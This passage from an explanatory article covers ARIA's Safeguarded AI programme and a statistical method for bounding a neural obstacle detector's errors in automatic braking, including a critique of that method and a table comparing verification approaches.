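Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple led in its first phase, was to provide the largest test of these ideas. One part, Technical Area 2, was to develop a general workflow in which advanced AI helps to build models and proofs. ARIA stopped choosing a team for the next phase of this work shortly before applications closed. In November 2025, it explained that Dalrymple had come to expect ordinary progress in frontier models to soon provide many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop (ARIA, 2025).

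The agency moved the effort into a broader version of Technical Area 1, which develops the programme's tools. Nora Ammann now directs the programme and has written a second version of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is shifting towards applications, with early work likely to focus on cybersecurity and microelectronics. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page still listed funding as open.

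These fields suit the approach because they mostly model programs or circuits, which engineers can specify exactly. A proof there can therefore avoid much of the uncertainty of interpreting a camera image. We would learn a good deal from success in these fields about writing and checking proofs, but much less about whether a perceived scene is good enough to support one.

### Bounding a detector's errors with statistics

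A rival approach keeps the learned detector and doesn't try to explain its answers. Engineers measure how often it fails and work out how those failures affect the whole vehicle. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle ahead.

They first divide the distance to the obstacle into bands, for example 5 m wide, and measure how often the network detects the obstacle in each band. They then replace each detection rate with a confidence interval, because a rate from a limited sample could be off by chance. They also widen the interval, because the network may do better at the near end of a band than at the far end. To estimate how much to widen it, they fit a smooth curve of detection probability against distance and measure how much the curve changes within the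 band.

Suppose the network detects the obstacle in 900 of 1,000 images in one band. If there are 40 bands and the engineers want to be 95% confident in all of them together, each interval needs a confidence of 99.875%, which gives a detection rate of roughly 87% to 93% for this band. If the curve rises by 4 percentage points across the band, the final interval is 83% to 97%.

A program called a model checker combines these intervals with a cautious model of the car's motion and brakes, and computes the lowest and highest possible probability of avoiding a collision. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability lies between these bounds with the chosen confidence, provided the widening is large enough in every band. They say this assumption largely held in their tests and leave its theoretical study to future work.

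They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a version of the YOLO11 detector. To measure detection rates, they drove towards a parked car 500 times at 6 m/s, which gave 181,000 data points. They then ran the braking system 500 times, starting from 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of those runs, so the true crash rate was probably between 62% and 70%.

The method's bounds contained this range for every band width tested. An earlier method used the raw detection rates, and its bounds never contained the true value. Without the widening step, the bounds were right only for narrow bands. This is good evidence that both corrections are necessary. In a companion test with an artificial detector, however, the bounds were very loose when the bands were wide. The method also revealed that the braking system was plainly unsafe.

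The parked car was a red Toyota Prius in every run, so the detection rates apply only to that car in that simulator. A detector that always missed blue cars would have produced the same rates. Testing more varied cars would also expose a problem with the method's model, which draws each detection independently, with a probability that depends only on distance. A detector that misses 10% of images at random has a one in ten billion chance of missing ten in a row of the same car, while a detector that always misses one car in ten has a one in ten chance. Both have a 90% detection rate in every distance band, so the model would be the same for both.

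The confidence intervals also assume independent measurements, but each run contributed about 360 successive images of the same car. The 181,000 data points therefore contain less information than the same number of independent measurements would, so the intervals may be too narrow.

### What each approach asks a verifier to trust

| Approach | What the verifier has to trust | What could defeat it |
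|---|---|---|
| Monitoring prediction error | The simulated tests that rule out systemic faults | A car that the detector finds in simulation and misses on the road |
| Proof relative to a world model | The world model and the estimate of ε | An object or movement that the model leaves out |
| Statistical bounds on a detector | The test data, and the assumptions about how errors vary with distance and from frame to frame | A car unlike those in the data |
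| Traditional emergency brake | Its sensor, and the limits on where it applies | A hazard that braking can't prevent |

An outsider can read and dispute a written world model before any test driving. The statistical approach doesn't allow this, but its evidence comes from the detector's actual performance, and it needs no account of how images arise. For a single, well-defined task with plenty of representative data, such as braking for a car ahead, the statistical safety case is probably the easier one to make today. It becomes harder to make as the variety of objects and conditions grows, because each combination needs its own data.

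The statistical approach treats perception as a black box, so it also works for inverse graphics. An engineer could use it to test the claim that small prediction errors confirm a model. They would take real drives with independently measured distances, sort the frames by residual size, and count the dangerous errors in each group. Suppose the reported distance is dangerously wrong in one frame in 50 when the residuals are large and in one in 100,000 when they are small. The residual would then be informative about safety, and the lower rate would be a starting point for estimating ε when the monitor raises no alarm. If the two rates were the same, re-rendering the scene would add nothing to the safety case.
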